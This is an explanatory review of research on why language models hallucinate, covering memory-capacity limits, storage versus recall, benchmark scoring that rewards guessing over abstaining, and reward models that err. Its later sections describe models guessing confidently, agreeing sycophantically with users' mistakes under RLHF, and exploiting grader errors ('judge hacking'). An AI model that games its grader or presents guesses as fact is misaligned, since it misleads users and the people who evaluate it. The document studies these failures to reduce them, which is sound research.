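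As predicted, many non-facts scored near 0, while others scored as high as the facts. The divergence between the two sets of scores was about 12% above the theoretical minimum given the losses that the models reached. Guo and Li estimate that the models stored about 2 bits per parameter. By the formula, a model that stored 2 bits per fact would accept a quarter of all non-facts.

Guo and Li also varied how much weight the loss gave to facts relative to non-facts. More weight on facts improved recall but sharply increased hallucination, and the models held less information per fact. They therefore recommend that training emphasise rejecting non-facts. With little weight on facts, both kinds of scores spread out, which the theory doesn't predict. When they shrank the set of possible strings until 30% of it was true, the divergence rose to 40–45% above the minimum.

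For a more realistic test, Guo and Li took Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained model with 2 billion parameters, and taught it 10,000 facts using LoRA, a method that freezes the original parameters and trains a small add-on. In some runs the facts were random 13-digit numbers, and in others they were ISBNs (book identification numbers) from the Open Library catalogue. To make false ISBNs, they kept a real four-digit prefix, chose the next eight digits at random and recomputed the final check digit.

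Over twelve runs, the divergence was 14–22% above the minimum. Results were no better for real ISBNs than for random numbers. Pretraining sped up learning but did not noticeably improve the final trade-off between memory and error. In one typical ISBN run, the model stored 3.44 bits per fact, and even a model that used those bits perfectly would accept about 9% of false ISBNs.

These results support the theorem's account of how a model errs when it has too little memory. They don't show that commercial models have too little, because the experiments restricted memory by design. The models also learned to classify statements, with false ones supplied as examples, whereas a base model learns to write text and sees few examples marked as false. Some of the "false" ISBNs may belong to real books outside the 10,000, so they are errors only under a closed-world assumption.

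### Rules and facts share one budget

A language model also has to learn grammar, arithmetic and other rules. Xu and colleagues extend the theory to a world that contains both rules and *atomic facts*, which no rule implies. They split the information that a model retains about its training data into three parts:

total = rules + atomic facts, given the rules + excess memorization

*Excess memorization* is the information about which examples happened to be in the training data that remains once the rules and facts are known. It therefore adds no information about what is true.

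Suppose the total is at most C bits, and there are n₁ atomic facts. Let C_rule be the least information a model must hold to have learned the rules to a given accuracy. If there are N equally likely systems of rules and the model has learned the right one perfectly, C_rule is log₂ N. Let C_gen be the least excess memorization consistent with the gap between the model's loss on training examples and on new ones. If the model accepts all atomic facts and these are rare among plausible statements, then its false-positive rate is at least

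2^(−(C − C_rule − C_gen)/n₁)

A model with a budget of 12 million bits and a million atomic facts to learn has 10 bits left for each fact if rules take up 1.5 million bits and excess memorization takes up 0.5 million. It then accepts at least 2^-10, or 1 in 1,024, of false atomic statements. (Xu and colleagues use natural logarithms, so their formula has e in place of 2.) If the rules take up 3.5 million bits instead, 8 bits are left for each fact, and the minimum rises to 1 in 256. A model can therefore learn its rules perfectly, generalise well to new examples, and still hallucinate about atomic facts.

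To test this, Xu and colleagues trained transformers with 0.66 million to 18.4 million parameters on artificial data resembling family trees. In a real family tree, the atomic facts might be that Alice's father is Bob and that Bob's mother is Carol, and these would combine under a rule to give the composite fact that Carol is Alice's grandmother. The researchers included every atomic fact in all the training data and varied the number of composite facts. They set the acceptance threshold just low enough to admit every true fact, then counted the false atomic statements that also passed.

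With 24,704 atomic facts and 4,096 rules, small and medium-sized models generally did best when composite facts made up an intermediate share of the data. This share mattered less for larger models. In a separate comparison using 16, 256 and 6,400 rules and the same number of training facts, models that had to learn more rules accepted more false atomic statements, though the problem was smaller in larger models.

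This fits the idea of a shared budget but doesn't establish it. The threshold had to accept the composite facts too, so a model that was bad at inferring one of them would accept more false atomic statements even if it remembered the atomic facts well. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the three kinds of information directly. *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) provides more direct evidence of competition. It trained models on facts together with examples of an abstract skill, such as judging whether a review is positive. The two interfered with each other, as they would if they shared capacity.

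Rules can also save memory, because a model that has learned a rule need not store its consequences. Whether models save memory this way may depend on how they are trained. In *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization*, a model that learned facts and their consequences seemed to store them separately. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, got the same result when they tuned only the learning rate and batch size. When they also tuned other training settings, models needed less space for data with rules than for random data.

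### How much a model can store

Researchers measure storage capacity by training models on random data, which contain a known amount of information and no patterns to exploit. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained transformers on random sequences of tokens and calculated how many fewer bits were needed to encode the sequences using each trained model. As the datasets grew, this saving rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of the parameters raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

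Basareh and colleagues used a stricter test, which required a model to answer every question about a set of random facts correctly. They looked for the smallest one-layer transformer that could pass after seeing each fact up to 40,000 times. For sets of 1,560 to 49,920 facts, the smallest successful models stored between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter. The total number of parameters grew roughly in proportion to the number of facts, although they report that the width of the network had to grow only with the logarithm of that number. This is because each person or thing in their data had its own list of parameters, and for the largest set these lists contained 99% of all parameters.

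How much a model stores also depends on its training. In an earlier study by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, which Basareh and colleagues discuss, models stored 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times but only 1 bit after 100 times. The lowest recent estimate for whole models, 0.78 bits per parameter, comes from *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), which measured what the models held at the end of training and did not check whether they had held more earlier in training.

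| Study | What the models stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random sequences | 3.5 to 3.8 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts, all answered correctly | 2.04 to 2.19 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies, each fact seen 1,000 times | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | The same, each fact seen 100 times | 1 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.78 |
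| Guo and Li | Random numbers and ISBNs, in a LoRA add-on | 0.17 to 0.27 |

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 100 billion parameters could hold 200 billion bits, enough to store more than 9 billion facts without error at 21.4 bits each. If all of this space were available for facts, limited memory would hardly explain why models get well-documented facts wrong.

### Why the usable budget may be smaller

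Guo and Li argue that only a small part of this capacity is available for arbitrary facts. One of their reasons is that training discourages memorization. Developers use methods such as weight decay, which pushes parameters towards zero, and several theories of generalization link good performance on new data to storing little information about the training data. This is the weaker reason because, as the division by Xu and colleagues shows, the gap in performance between training and new examples sets a minimum for excess memorization but doesn't limit how many facts a model stores, so a model could store many facts and still generalize well.

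Guo and Li's other reason, which seems more convincing, is that models use their memory first for rules and common patterns, because these reduce the loss on far more text. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, such a model can hold only 3.6 gigabytes. Text can be compressed, but not nearly enough to make up the difference. When they trained models on real text, the models memorized particular passages until their memory was full. With more data, the models held less about particular passages and more about general patterns.

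Guo and Li also cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues on 400,000 invented profiles. A model with about 253 million parameters correctly answered only about 40% of questions about people who appeared four times in training, and one with 7.2 million parameters got almost all of them wrong. The models wrote fluent false profiles instead of abstaining. But four appearances may be too few to learn from, whatever the model's capacity.

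Real training also falls short of the optimum in the theorem. Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026) show in *Cram Less to Fit More* that when the training facts contain more information than a model can hold, it answers fewer questions correctly than its capacity would allow. This shortfall is larger when some facts are much more common than others. They then used the training loss to select data with fewer facts and more even frequencies. A model with 110 million parameters trained on the selected data memorized 1.3 times as many facts from Wikipedia as with standard training, matching a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on the full dataset.

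### Stored facts that a model cannot recall

If memory limits what commercial models know, larger models should know obscure facts that smaller ones don't, and better training methods should not help much. Li (2026) tested this in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* with 1,400 questions about facts ranging from well known to very obscure. Across 93 models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of parameters, which accounted for 91% of the variation in accuracy. After adjusting for size, newer models did not know significantly more than older ones, although small models have improved quickly on tests of reasoning.

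Some of these models use only part of their parameters for each token. Their total parameter count predicted their knowledge better than the number used per token, as one would expect if the limit is storage rather than computation. But larger models usually train on more text too, so size may not fully explain why they know more. Li's main score treats refusals and false answers the same, so it measures missing knowledge rather than hallucination.

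*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against the memory explanation. The study tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and measured storage separately from recall. A model counted as having stored a fact if it usually completed the statement or answered a question about it correctly when given the passage that came before the fact in the article. It counted as knowing the fact only if it could also answer four questions without that passage, including two that reversed the direction of the fact.

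GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but couldn't recall 25–33% of them without step-by-step reasoning. With reasoning, models recalled 40–65% of the stored facts that they couldn't recall directly. For the strongest models, obscure facts were only a few percentage points less likely to be stored than popular ones, but often more than 25 points less likely to be recalled. Guo and Li's theorem can't explain these failures by a lack of memory, because the models had stored the facts.

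The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Developers probably favour Wikipedia in training, so even its obscure articles are likely to be well represented. Li's hardest questions include ones asking for the research field of computer scientists with 10 to 50 citations, which even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters couldn't answer reliably. The passage before a fact may also help a model guess it, in which case the Wikipedia test overstates what the model has stored. Limited memory is a plausible cause of false statements about the most obscure facts, including many invented references. When the strongest models get facts in Wikipedia wrong, they have mostly stored the facts but fail to recall them.

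### Looking facts up

A model that can search a database doesn't need to keep every fact in its parameters. Guo and Li point out that their limit doesn't apply to such a model, because the memory budget covers only the parameters. In the example with 10 bits per fact, a database that uses the full 21.4 bits per fact would remove all 977 false positives. According to *Tool use is provably more scalable than in-weight memory*, a model's parameter count limits how many facts it can memorize, but a simple mechanism for querying a database lets it recall any number. Models that used such a tool also did better in controlled experiments.

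A model that can look facts up only has to learn one search procedure, instead of one association per fact. According to Xu and colleagues' formula, moving facts out of the parameters also leaves more room for rules. A search that finds nothing gives the model a reason to abstain, whereas an optimal model that relies on its own memory gives some non-facts the same score as a fact.

A database would make up for a model's limited memory even if it only repeated the training data, as Kalai and Vempala suggested for references. It would also help with facts that the model has stored but can't recall, so retrieval would be useful whether storage or recall is the main problem. The model would still have to search when it should, find the right entry and report it correctly.

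## Grading that rewards guessing

A model that lacks a fact, or has stored it but can't recall it, can still avoid a false statement by saying "I don't know." Post-training could teach models to do this, and developers know several methods that reduce hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist anyway because most tests of language models mark each answer right or wrong and give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. Developers who choose models and training methods by these scores will tend to choose the ones that guess.

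Suppose two models take a 100-question test scored by the percentage of correct answers. Each can reliably answer 40 of the questions and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. One model abstains on the other 60 and scores 40% with no false statements. The other guesses on all 60 and scores 55% on average, despite making about 45 false statements.

### Why abstaining never gives the best score

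Let R_c be the set of plausible responses to a question c, and A_c the set of those that abstain. A *binary grader* g_c gives every response a score of 0 or 1, with 0 for every abstention and 1 for at least one other response. The test-taker knows this much but doesn't know which responses earn the 1. Its beliefs about them form a probability distribution ρ_c over binary graders. Kalai and colleagues prove that, whatever these beliefs are, no response in A_c maximises the expected score

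E[g_c(r)], with g_c drawn from ρ_c.

The proof is short. An abstention has an expected score of 0. Every possible grader accepts at least one response that doesn't abstain, so the probabilities that each of these responses is correct add up to at least 1. There are finitely many responses, so at least one of them has a positive probability of being correct. Its expected score equals that probability, so it is higher than the score for abstaining.

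If a model knows nothing about a person's birthday, guessing any date has an expected score of 1/365, which is small but higher than the zero it would get for not answering. Guessing still has the higher expected score when the model can use a search engine but the search fails to produce a confident answer.

The observation doesn't apply to tests on which "I don't know" is the correct answer. One question in BBQ, a test of social bias, describes a Christian and a Muslim fleeing the scene of a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb. The description doesn't identify the bomber, so a model earns credit for answering "I don't know."

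The observation also applies only to whether a model answers, not to how confident it sounds. A grader that checks only the date would give "My best guess is 10 September" the same mark as "10 September". Right-or-wrong scoring is therefore a better explanation of why a model would guess than of why it would present its guess as a fact.

### Error penalties and confidence thresholds

A test can discourage guessing by subtracting points for errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. A model whose answer has a probability q of being right then has an expected score of

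q − (1 − q)L

if it answers. This is greater than 0 exactly when q is greater than L/(1 + L). Calling this threshold t and solving for L gives

L = t/(1 − t)

| Confidence threshold t | Penalty for an error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 9 |

The preprint mistakenly gives the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2, which would put the threshold at two thirds. With a penalty of 1, the guessing model in the example scores 55 − 45 = 10, and the cautious model still scores 40. With a penalty of 3, the guessing model scores −80. The two models tie at a penalty of 1/3, where the threshold equals the 25% chance that a guess is right.

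Some human exams have long worked this way. According to *Paper close reading*, the SAT, an American university admissions test, used to deduct a quarter of a point for a wrong answer, which sets the threshold at 20%. Each question had five choices, so on average a blind guess gained nothing, but guessing after ruling out one choice raised a student's score.

A test can create the same incentive by giving t points for an abstention and none for an error. Subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t turns this rule into the one that penalizes errors. Kalai and colleagues prefer to give credit for abstentions in their experiment because that rule is easier to explain. If abstaining earns 75% of the credit, a test-taker should answer only when more than 75% sure.

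No single penalty suits every use. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for an elevator, so they propose stating each question's penalty in the question itself, which they call an *open rubric*. If the penalty is unstated, the model has to settle on one level of caution, and a test with a different penalty will favour a different model. Stating the penalty allows one model to do best at every threshold by abstaining whenever its chance of being right falls below the threshold. They call this *behavioural calibration*. An auditor can check it by comparing how often the model is right and wrong at different thresholds, without asking the model for probabilities.

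### Ten benchmarks

To find out how common right-or-wrong scoring is, Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks (standard tests for models) that were prominent in mid-2025. Eight came from HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, which combine existing tests. The other two, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, have their own leaderboards.

| Benchmark | Task | Scoring | Credit for "I don't know" |
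|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | Multiple choice | None |
| MMLU-Pro | Questions in many academic subjects | Multiple choice | None |
| IFEval | Following formatting instructions | Automatic checks | None |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad mathematics | Match with the known answer | None |
| WildBench | Requests from real users | Marks from 1 to 10 by a language model | Partial |
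| BBH | 23 difficult reasoning tasks | Multiple choice or exact match | None |
| MATH, level 5 | Competition mathematics | Match with the known answer | None |
| MuSR | Reasoning in several steps | Multiple choice | None |
| SWE-bench | Repairing real software | Whether the repair passes tests | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | Multiple choice or match with the known answer | None |

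Even WildBench may reward guessing. Its instructions give 3 or 4 points to a response that doesn't help the user in a meaningful way, which would probably include "I don't know", and 5 or 6 points to a fair response with some factual errors.

Humanity's Last Exam also measures the calibration error of models' stated confidence. But Kalai and colleagues note that a model has no calibration error if it always answers wrongly and states 0% confidence, even though it hallucinates every time.

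Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and HELM as a whole includes hundreds of tests, some of which accept "I don't know". But the sample covers tests that developers used to advertise their models. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, included results for GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam.

One might expect a separate hallucination test to solve the problem. A single test can cure some bad habits, as Kalai and colleagues explain with the example of models that start too many responses with "Certainly". Dropping the word costs a model nothing on other tests, but abstaining lowers its score on most of them. Suppose a developer averages ten tests with equal weight, and only one of them subtracts a point for errors. For a model that behaves the same way on all ten, answering beats abstaining if

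9q + q − (1 − q) > 0

which holds whenever q is greater than 1/11, or about 9%. The same penalty on all ten tests would put the threshold at 50%. This is why Kalai and colleagues want to change the scoring of the main benchmarks instead of adding new ones.

### The SimpleQA experiment

Kalai and colleagues then tested how the scoring rule would affect a developer's decision to adopt a method that reduces hallucinations. They used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as which years a particular nineteenth-century Mexican politician was vice president. In February 2026, they put these questions to four leading models with default settings and had another model, GPT-4.1, grade the answers.

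The method was a *consistency check*. The model answers the question twice, independently, and then judges whether its two answers agree. It gives the first answer if they do and abstains if they don't. A model that makes up an answer will often make up a different one the second time.

The table gives each model's accuracy and its score with a penalty of 1 point per error, both when the question didn't mention the scoring rule and when it did.

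| Model | Accuracy, rule unstated | Score with penalty, rule unstated | Accuracy, rule stated | Score with penalty, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| … with check | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| … with check | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| … with check | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
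| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| … with check | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

(The instructions published with the code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, list GPT-5.2 where the article has GPT-5.)

When the rule was unstated, the difference between the first two columns is the share of questions the model got wrong. The check reduced this share from 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro, from 44% to 14% for GPT-5, from 47% to 15% for Grok 4 and from 30% to 20% for Claude Opus 4.5. It also discarded some right answers, so every model's accuracy fell, by 3 to 13 percentage points. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check. A penalty of slightly more than half a point per error would have been enough for the check to raise all four models' scores.

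Once the questions included the rule, the check improved every score, including plain accuracy, which rose by only 1 or 2 points. The procedure for accuracy was different. With no penalty, the instructions told the models never to abstain, so the check picked the better of the two answers instead of withholding one.

Claude Opus 4.5 gained the most accuracy from a stated rule. It had abstained on about a third of the questions, and its accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when it was told to guess. GPT-5's lead over it shrank from 12 points to 4, which means that much of the original lead reflected a difference in caution rather than knowledge.

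Stating a penalty made the models more cautious, but they still answered too often. Without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better to abstain on every question. They evidently answered many questions on which their chance of being right was well below the stated threshold.

Two smaller OpenAI models show how accuracy can hide a large difference in errors.

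| Model | Rule | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Unstated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Unstated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Stated, no penalty | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | Stated, no penalty | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

The older o4-mini looks better than GPT-5-mini if only accuracy is counted, but it made nearly four times as many errors. When GPT-5-mini was told to guess, its accuracy rose by 5.8 points and overtook o4-mini's. It answered about another 62% of the questions, but only about 9% of those extra answers were right, so it had mostly been right to abstain.

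### What is proved and what is conjectured

The observation about abstention is a theorem about a test-taker that maximises its expected score. Whether developers train models to be such test-takers is an empirical question. Kalai and colleagues write that developers in effect optimise benchmark scores throughout their work, including when they select data, architectures and algorithms, but they offer no measurements of this. On OpenAI's website, they concede that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations, but say that scoreboards based on accuracy motivate developers to build models that guess.

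Because the SimpleQA experiment involved no training, it shows only that accuracy would give a developer a reason to reject one particular method, not that any developer has rejected a method for this reason. OpenAI's release of GPT-5-mini is evidence against a strong version of the claim, since OpenAI accepted lower accuracy on SimpleQA in exchange for fewer errors.

*Paper close reading* also raises the possibility that multiple-choice tests do users no harm, because developers might train a model to guess on them and to be careful elsewhere. Kalai and colleagues assume that this separation mostly fails and that models behave as if they were always taking an exam. Open rubrics are meant to make the separation easier by telling the model when it is being tested.

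The wording of a question can affect whether a model guesses. When the commentator asked DeepSeek's default chat model the preprint's question about Adam Kalai's birthday, it gave three wrong dates. When the prompt also gave it the option of saying that it didn't know, it abstained. The model could evidently detect that it lacked the fact, but it guessed by default. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 abstained even with the original prompt.

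### Falling error rates and rising scores

The commentator's main objection is that the leading closed models now hallucinate much less, even though their benchmark scores have kept rising. If developers train models to maximise these scores, and the scores reward guessing, hallucination should persist or get worse as scores rise.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge in the Nature article that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models, but say that further progress may depend as much on what developers measure as on what they build. The falling error rate doesn't by itself show that models have learned to abstain, because a model that learns more facts will make fewer errors even if it still guesses whenever it is unsure.

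Data from the testing company Artificial Analysis help to separate the two. Its *AA-Omniscience* benchmark originally contained 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which amounts to a penalty of 1 and a threshold of 50%. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above zero, with Claude 4.1 Opus leading at 4.8 (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

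Scores have risen a great deal since then. The table shows the most accurate model in each of three later rankings. The percentage of wrong answers is calculated from the other two figures.

| Model | Right | Net score | Wrong | Neither | Wrong, as a share of all responses that weren't right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 20 | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 43 | 24% | 9% | 73% |
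| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 67 | 12% | 9% | 57% |

The last row comes from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026, which leaves out questions that had become too easy. Errors fell by two thirds over the three rankings, but the share of questions on which the model abstained or gave a partial answer hardly changed. These models made fewer errors mainly because they knew more. Claude Fable 5.2 still gives a wrong answer, rather than a partial one or none, to more than half of the questions it doesn't get right.

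However, choosing the most accurate models favours those that guess, and other models have changed differently. Artificial Analysis calls the share in the last column the *hallucination rate*. On version 1.1, it is only 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, so when these models don't give the right answer, they almost always abstain or answer partially. They therefore answer at most 4% of all questions wrongly. On SimpleQA, without being told the rule, the older Gemini 3 Pro abstained on only about 1% of questions and answered 28% wrongly. The two tests aren't directly comparable, but such a large difference suggests that Google changed how readily its models guess.

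A low hallucination rate doesn't require much knowledge. On the earlier question set, Artificial Analysis measured the lowest rate, 1%, for a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B. A model that always abstained would have a rate of 0% and a net score of 0. Similarly, Kalai and colleagues note that a small model that knows no Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, whereas a model that knows a little has to work out whether it knows enough to answer.

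The Gemini 4 results support the objection because they show that a developer can evidently build a model that abstains despite right-or-wrong benchmarks. But they don't refute the claim that scoring influences developers, because some of the scoring had changed by then.

### Changes to the scoring

Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into an Intelligence Index. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks to harder business tests*, version 4.0 dropped MMLU-Pro, one of the ten benchmarks in the survey, and added AA-Omniscience. In version 5.0, according to Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the total score, and avoiding hallucinations on it makes up 5%.

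The 5% weight on avoiding hallucinations is enough that a model with high accuracy gains on this part of the index by abstaining more. If the index simply adds the weighted percentages, Claude Fable 5.2 earns 7.9 points for accuracy and about 2.1 for avoiding hallucinations, or 10.0 out of 15. If it withheld all its wrong answers, and had to withhold an equal number of right ones to do so, its accuracy would fall to 67% and its hallucination rate to zero, and it would earn 6.7 + 5 = 11.7 points.

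Other changes to grading also discourage guessing. Artificial Analysis also uses a multiple-choice version of Humanity's Last Exam with an option to decline. In its version of a test of legal work, built with the company Harvey, a document that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. Developers have started to report such measures too. Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, which includes a net score that subtracts a point for each error. None of these is the kind of open rubric they propose, in which the penalty varies from question to question and the model can read it.

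### Rewards for abstention and for stated confidence

Developers can also use these scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. A reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −L for an error favours a model that answers only when its confidence exceeds t. If every training question has the same unstated penalty, the model learns one level of caution for all purposes. If the penalty varies and each question states it, the model could learn to adjust its caution to the penalty.

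A large penalty could lead a model to abstain on every question. The four models in the SimpleQA experiment scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so a model like them could increase its reward right away by doing so. Training might then stall before the model learned to tell which of its answers were reliable.

Another option is to reward accurate statements of confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* by Damani and colleagues (2025), which Kalai and colleagues cite, concerns training language models to reason about their uncertainty. The *Brier score*, a standard measure of forecasts, shows how such a reward can work. The model gives an answer along with a confidence s between 0 and 1. It earns 1 point if the answer is right, and loses the squared difference between s and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability q of being right, the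 expected reward is

q − q(1 − s)² − (1 − q)s²

The expected score is highest when s equals q, where it equals q². The model therefore does best by choosing its most probable answer and stating that answer's true chance of being right. If an answer has a 25% chance of being right, stating 25% confidence scores 0.0625 on average, while stating 100% confidence scores −0.5.

Because q² is never negative, a model trained this way has no reason to abstain, whether on every question or only on hard ones. It will give a bad guess with low confidence instead of withholding it. Kalai and colleagues think it is better to withhold such guesses in many applications, particularly from users who ignore warnings about low confidence. Software could do this by hiding every answer whose stated confidence is below a threshold chosen for the application.

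## Mistakes by graders and reward models

All of these scoring rules assume that the grader can tell a right answer from a wrong one. *Paper close reading* doesn't need that assumption to explain why hallucinations survive. Human raters and reward models have limited knowledge, so they can score a plausible falsehood as correct. Post-training then reinforces the falsehood over "I don't know", except on questions that the grader can be expected to mark correctly.

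The commentator suspected that Kalai and colleagues would not distinguish information missing from the model from information missing from the grader. For example, a model might be asked for an obscure person's birthday. If the grader has the date and the model doesn't, a made-up date earns nothing, and credit for abstaining can teach the model to abstain. If neither has it, the grader can only judge plausibility, and a made-up date looks just like the true one. If only the model has it, the true date earns no more than any other. If the grader has a wrong date, it marks the true one down.

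In that last case, a false answer isn't a guess. The commentator thought that Kalai and colleagues might not call it a hallucination, since their abstract describes models that guess when uncertain. But it is still a plausible falsehood, and it misleads users who read it.

### From comparisons to rewards

People can't mark every response in a training run, so developers collect a limited number of human judgements and train a reward model to predict them. Typically a rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The reward model gives each response y a number r(y). In the widely used Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers y to y′ is

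P(y preferred to y′) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a difference of 0.405 gives 60%. Developers then train the language model to produce responses with high rewards, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the ideal result of this training, which gives each response the probability

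p̂_new(y) = p̂_old(y) × e^(βr(y))/Z

Here β measures how strongly training shifts the model toward high-reward answers, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Whether an answer is true affects the result only through the raters' choices.

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief. Suppose a model agrees with a certain mistake 30% of the time and corrects it otherwise, and raters prefer the agreeing response in 60% of comparisons. With β = 1, the trained model agrees 39% of the time. With β = 5, it agrees 76% of the time, even though raters only slightly prefer agreement.

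They prove that, in general, a behaviour becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with e^(βr) in the original model's responses. A few agreeing responses with extremely high rewards can therefore increase agreement under strong training, even if agreeing responses have lower rewards on average. A model that almost never agreed with the mistake initially will change little. In their experiments, gaps in reward between agreement and correction were common and shifted the model's behaviour in every configuration tested.

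Raters seem to have the bias this analysis requires. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), Sharma and colleagues analysed existing human comparisons and found that raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's views.

### Guessing with a fallible grader

A small calculation, meant only as an illustration, shows how a grader's mistakes change the incentive to guess. The grader gives 1 point for an answer it accepts, t for an abstention and 0 for an answer it rejects. It accepts every correct answer, but it also accepts a false answer with probability q. If the model's answer has a probability a of being right, the expected score for answering is a + (1 − a)q. Answering therefore beats abstaining when

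a > (t − q)/(1 − q)

With a perfect grader, q is 0 and the threshold is t. Suppose t is 0.75.

| False answers accepted (q) | Answering pays above |
|---|---|
| 0% | 75% |
| 25% | 67% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 17% |
| more than 75% | always |

When q exceeds t, even an answer that is certainly false scores higher on average than abstaining. A developer who knew q could restore a threshold of 75% by raising the credit for abstaining to 0.75 + 0.25q, which is 0.875 when q is 0.5. But q varies between questions and can rise during training.

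Graders also reject correct answers. If the grader accepts a correct answer with probability v, and v is greater than q, the threshold becomes (t − q)/(v − q). When v is below t, the threshold is greater than 1, so the model scores better on average by abstaining even if it is certain of the answer.

### When the model knows the truth

A grader can also reward a falsehood more than the truth when the model knows the true answer. Suppose the grader accepts the true answer with probability v and a particular falsehood with probability w. The model's expected reward is higher for the falsehood whenever w is greater than v.

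For example, the falsehood might be a popular misconception that the grader accepts 80% of the time, while it accepts the truth only 60% of the time. With t = 0.75, the falsehood earns 0.8 points on average, abstaining earns 0.75 and the truth earns 0.6. More training data or a larger memory wouldn't help, because the model already has the fact. Penalizing rejected answers wouldn't make the truth score higher than the falsehood either, because the grader rejects the truth more often.

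### Random mistakes

A grader that errs at random does much less damage. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, study a common method in which the model answers a question several times and training raises the probability of the answers that score above the group's average. They assume that the grader accepts every right answer with the same probability v and every wrong answer with the same probability q, and they write J for the difference v − q. In the simplest version, the model's probability m of answering wrongly changes at the rate

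dm/dt = −η × (J/σ) × m²(1 − m)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the scores. Everything on the right apart from J and the minus sign is positive, so J alone determines the direction. If J is positive, wrong answers die out. If it is negative, they take over, and at zero the model learns nothing. As long as J is positive, noise affects only the speed of training. With J = 0.5, training takes roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect grader.

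To test this, Rad and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters to write Python programs and deliberately corrupted its scores. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. The formula also implies that training can't help a model that is always wrong on a question, because the model never produces a right answer to reinforce.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also varied the two error rates separately. When neither rate exceeded 30%, the best average score on unit tests, which check whether a program works, stayed between 0.87 and 0.91. It fell to 0.78 when both rates were 50%, where marks are unrelated to correctness. Nearly all of these figures come from single runs, so small differences between them mean little.

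Real graders don't accept all wrong answers equally often. Suppose a grader accepts the truth 80% of the time, nine falsehoods 10% of the time each, and a tenth falsehood 95% of the time. Averaged over the ten falsehoods, q is 18.5%, so J is well above zero. But the tenth falsehood still scores higher than any other answer, so a model that maximises its score will produce it.

### Mistakes that training finds

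Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on school mathematics problems, using other language models as judges. The judges saw each solution but not the correct answer. At a cutoff that passed 80% of correct solutions, the judges at first passed between 16% and 56% of wrong ones, so J was positive in all twelve pairs of model and judge.

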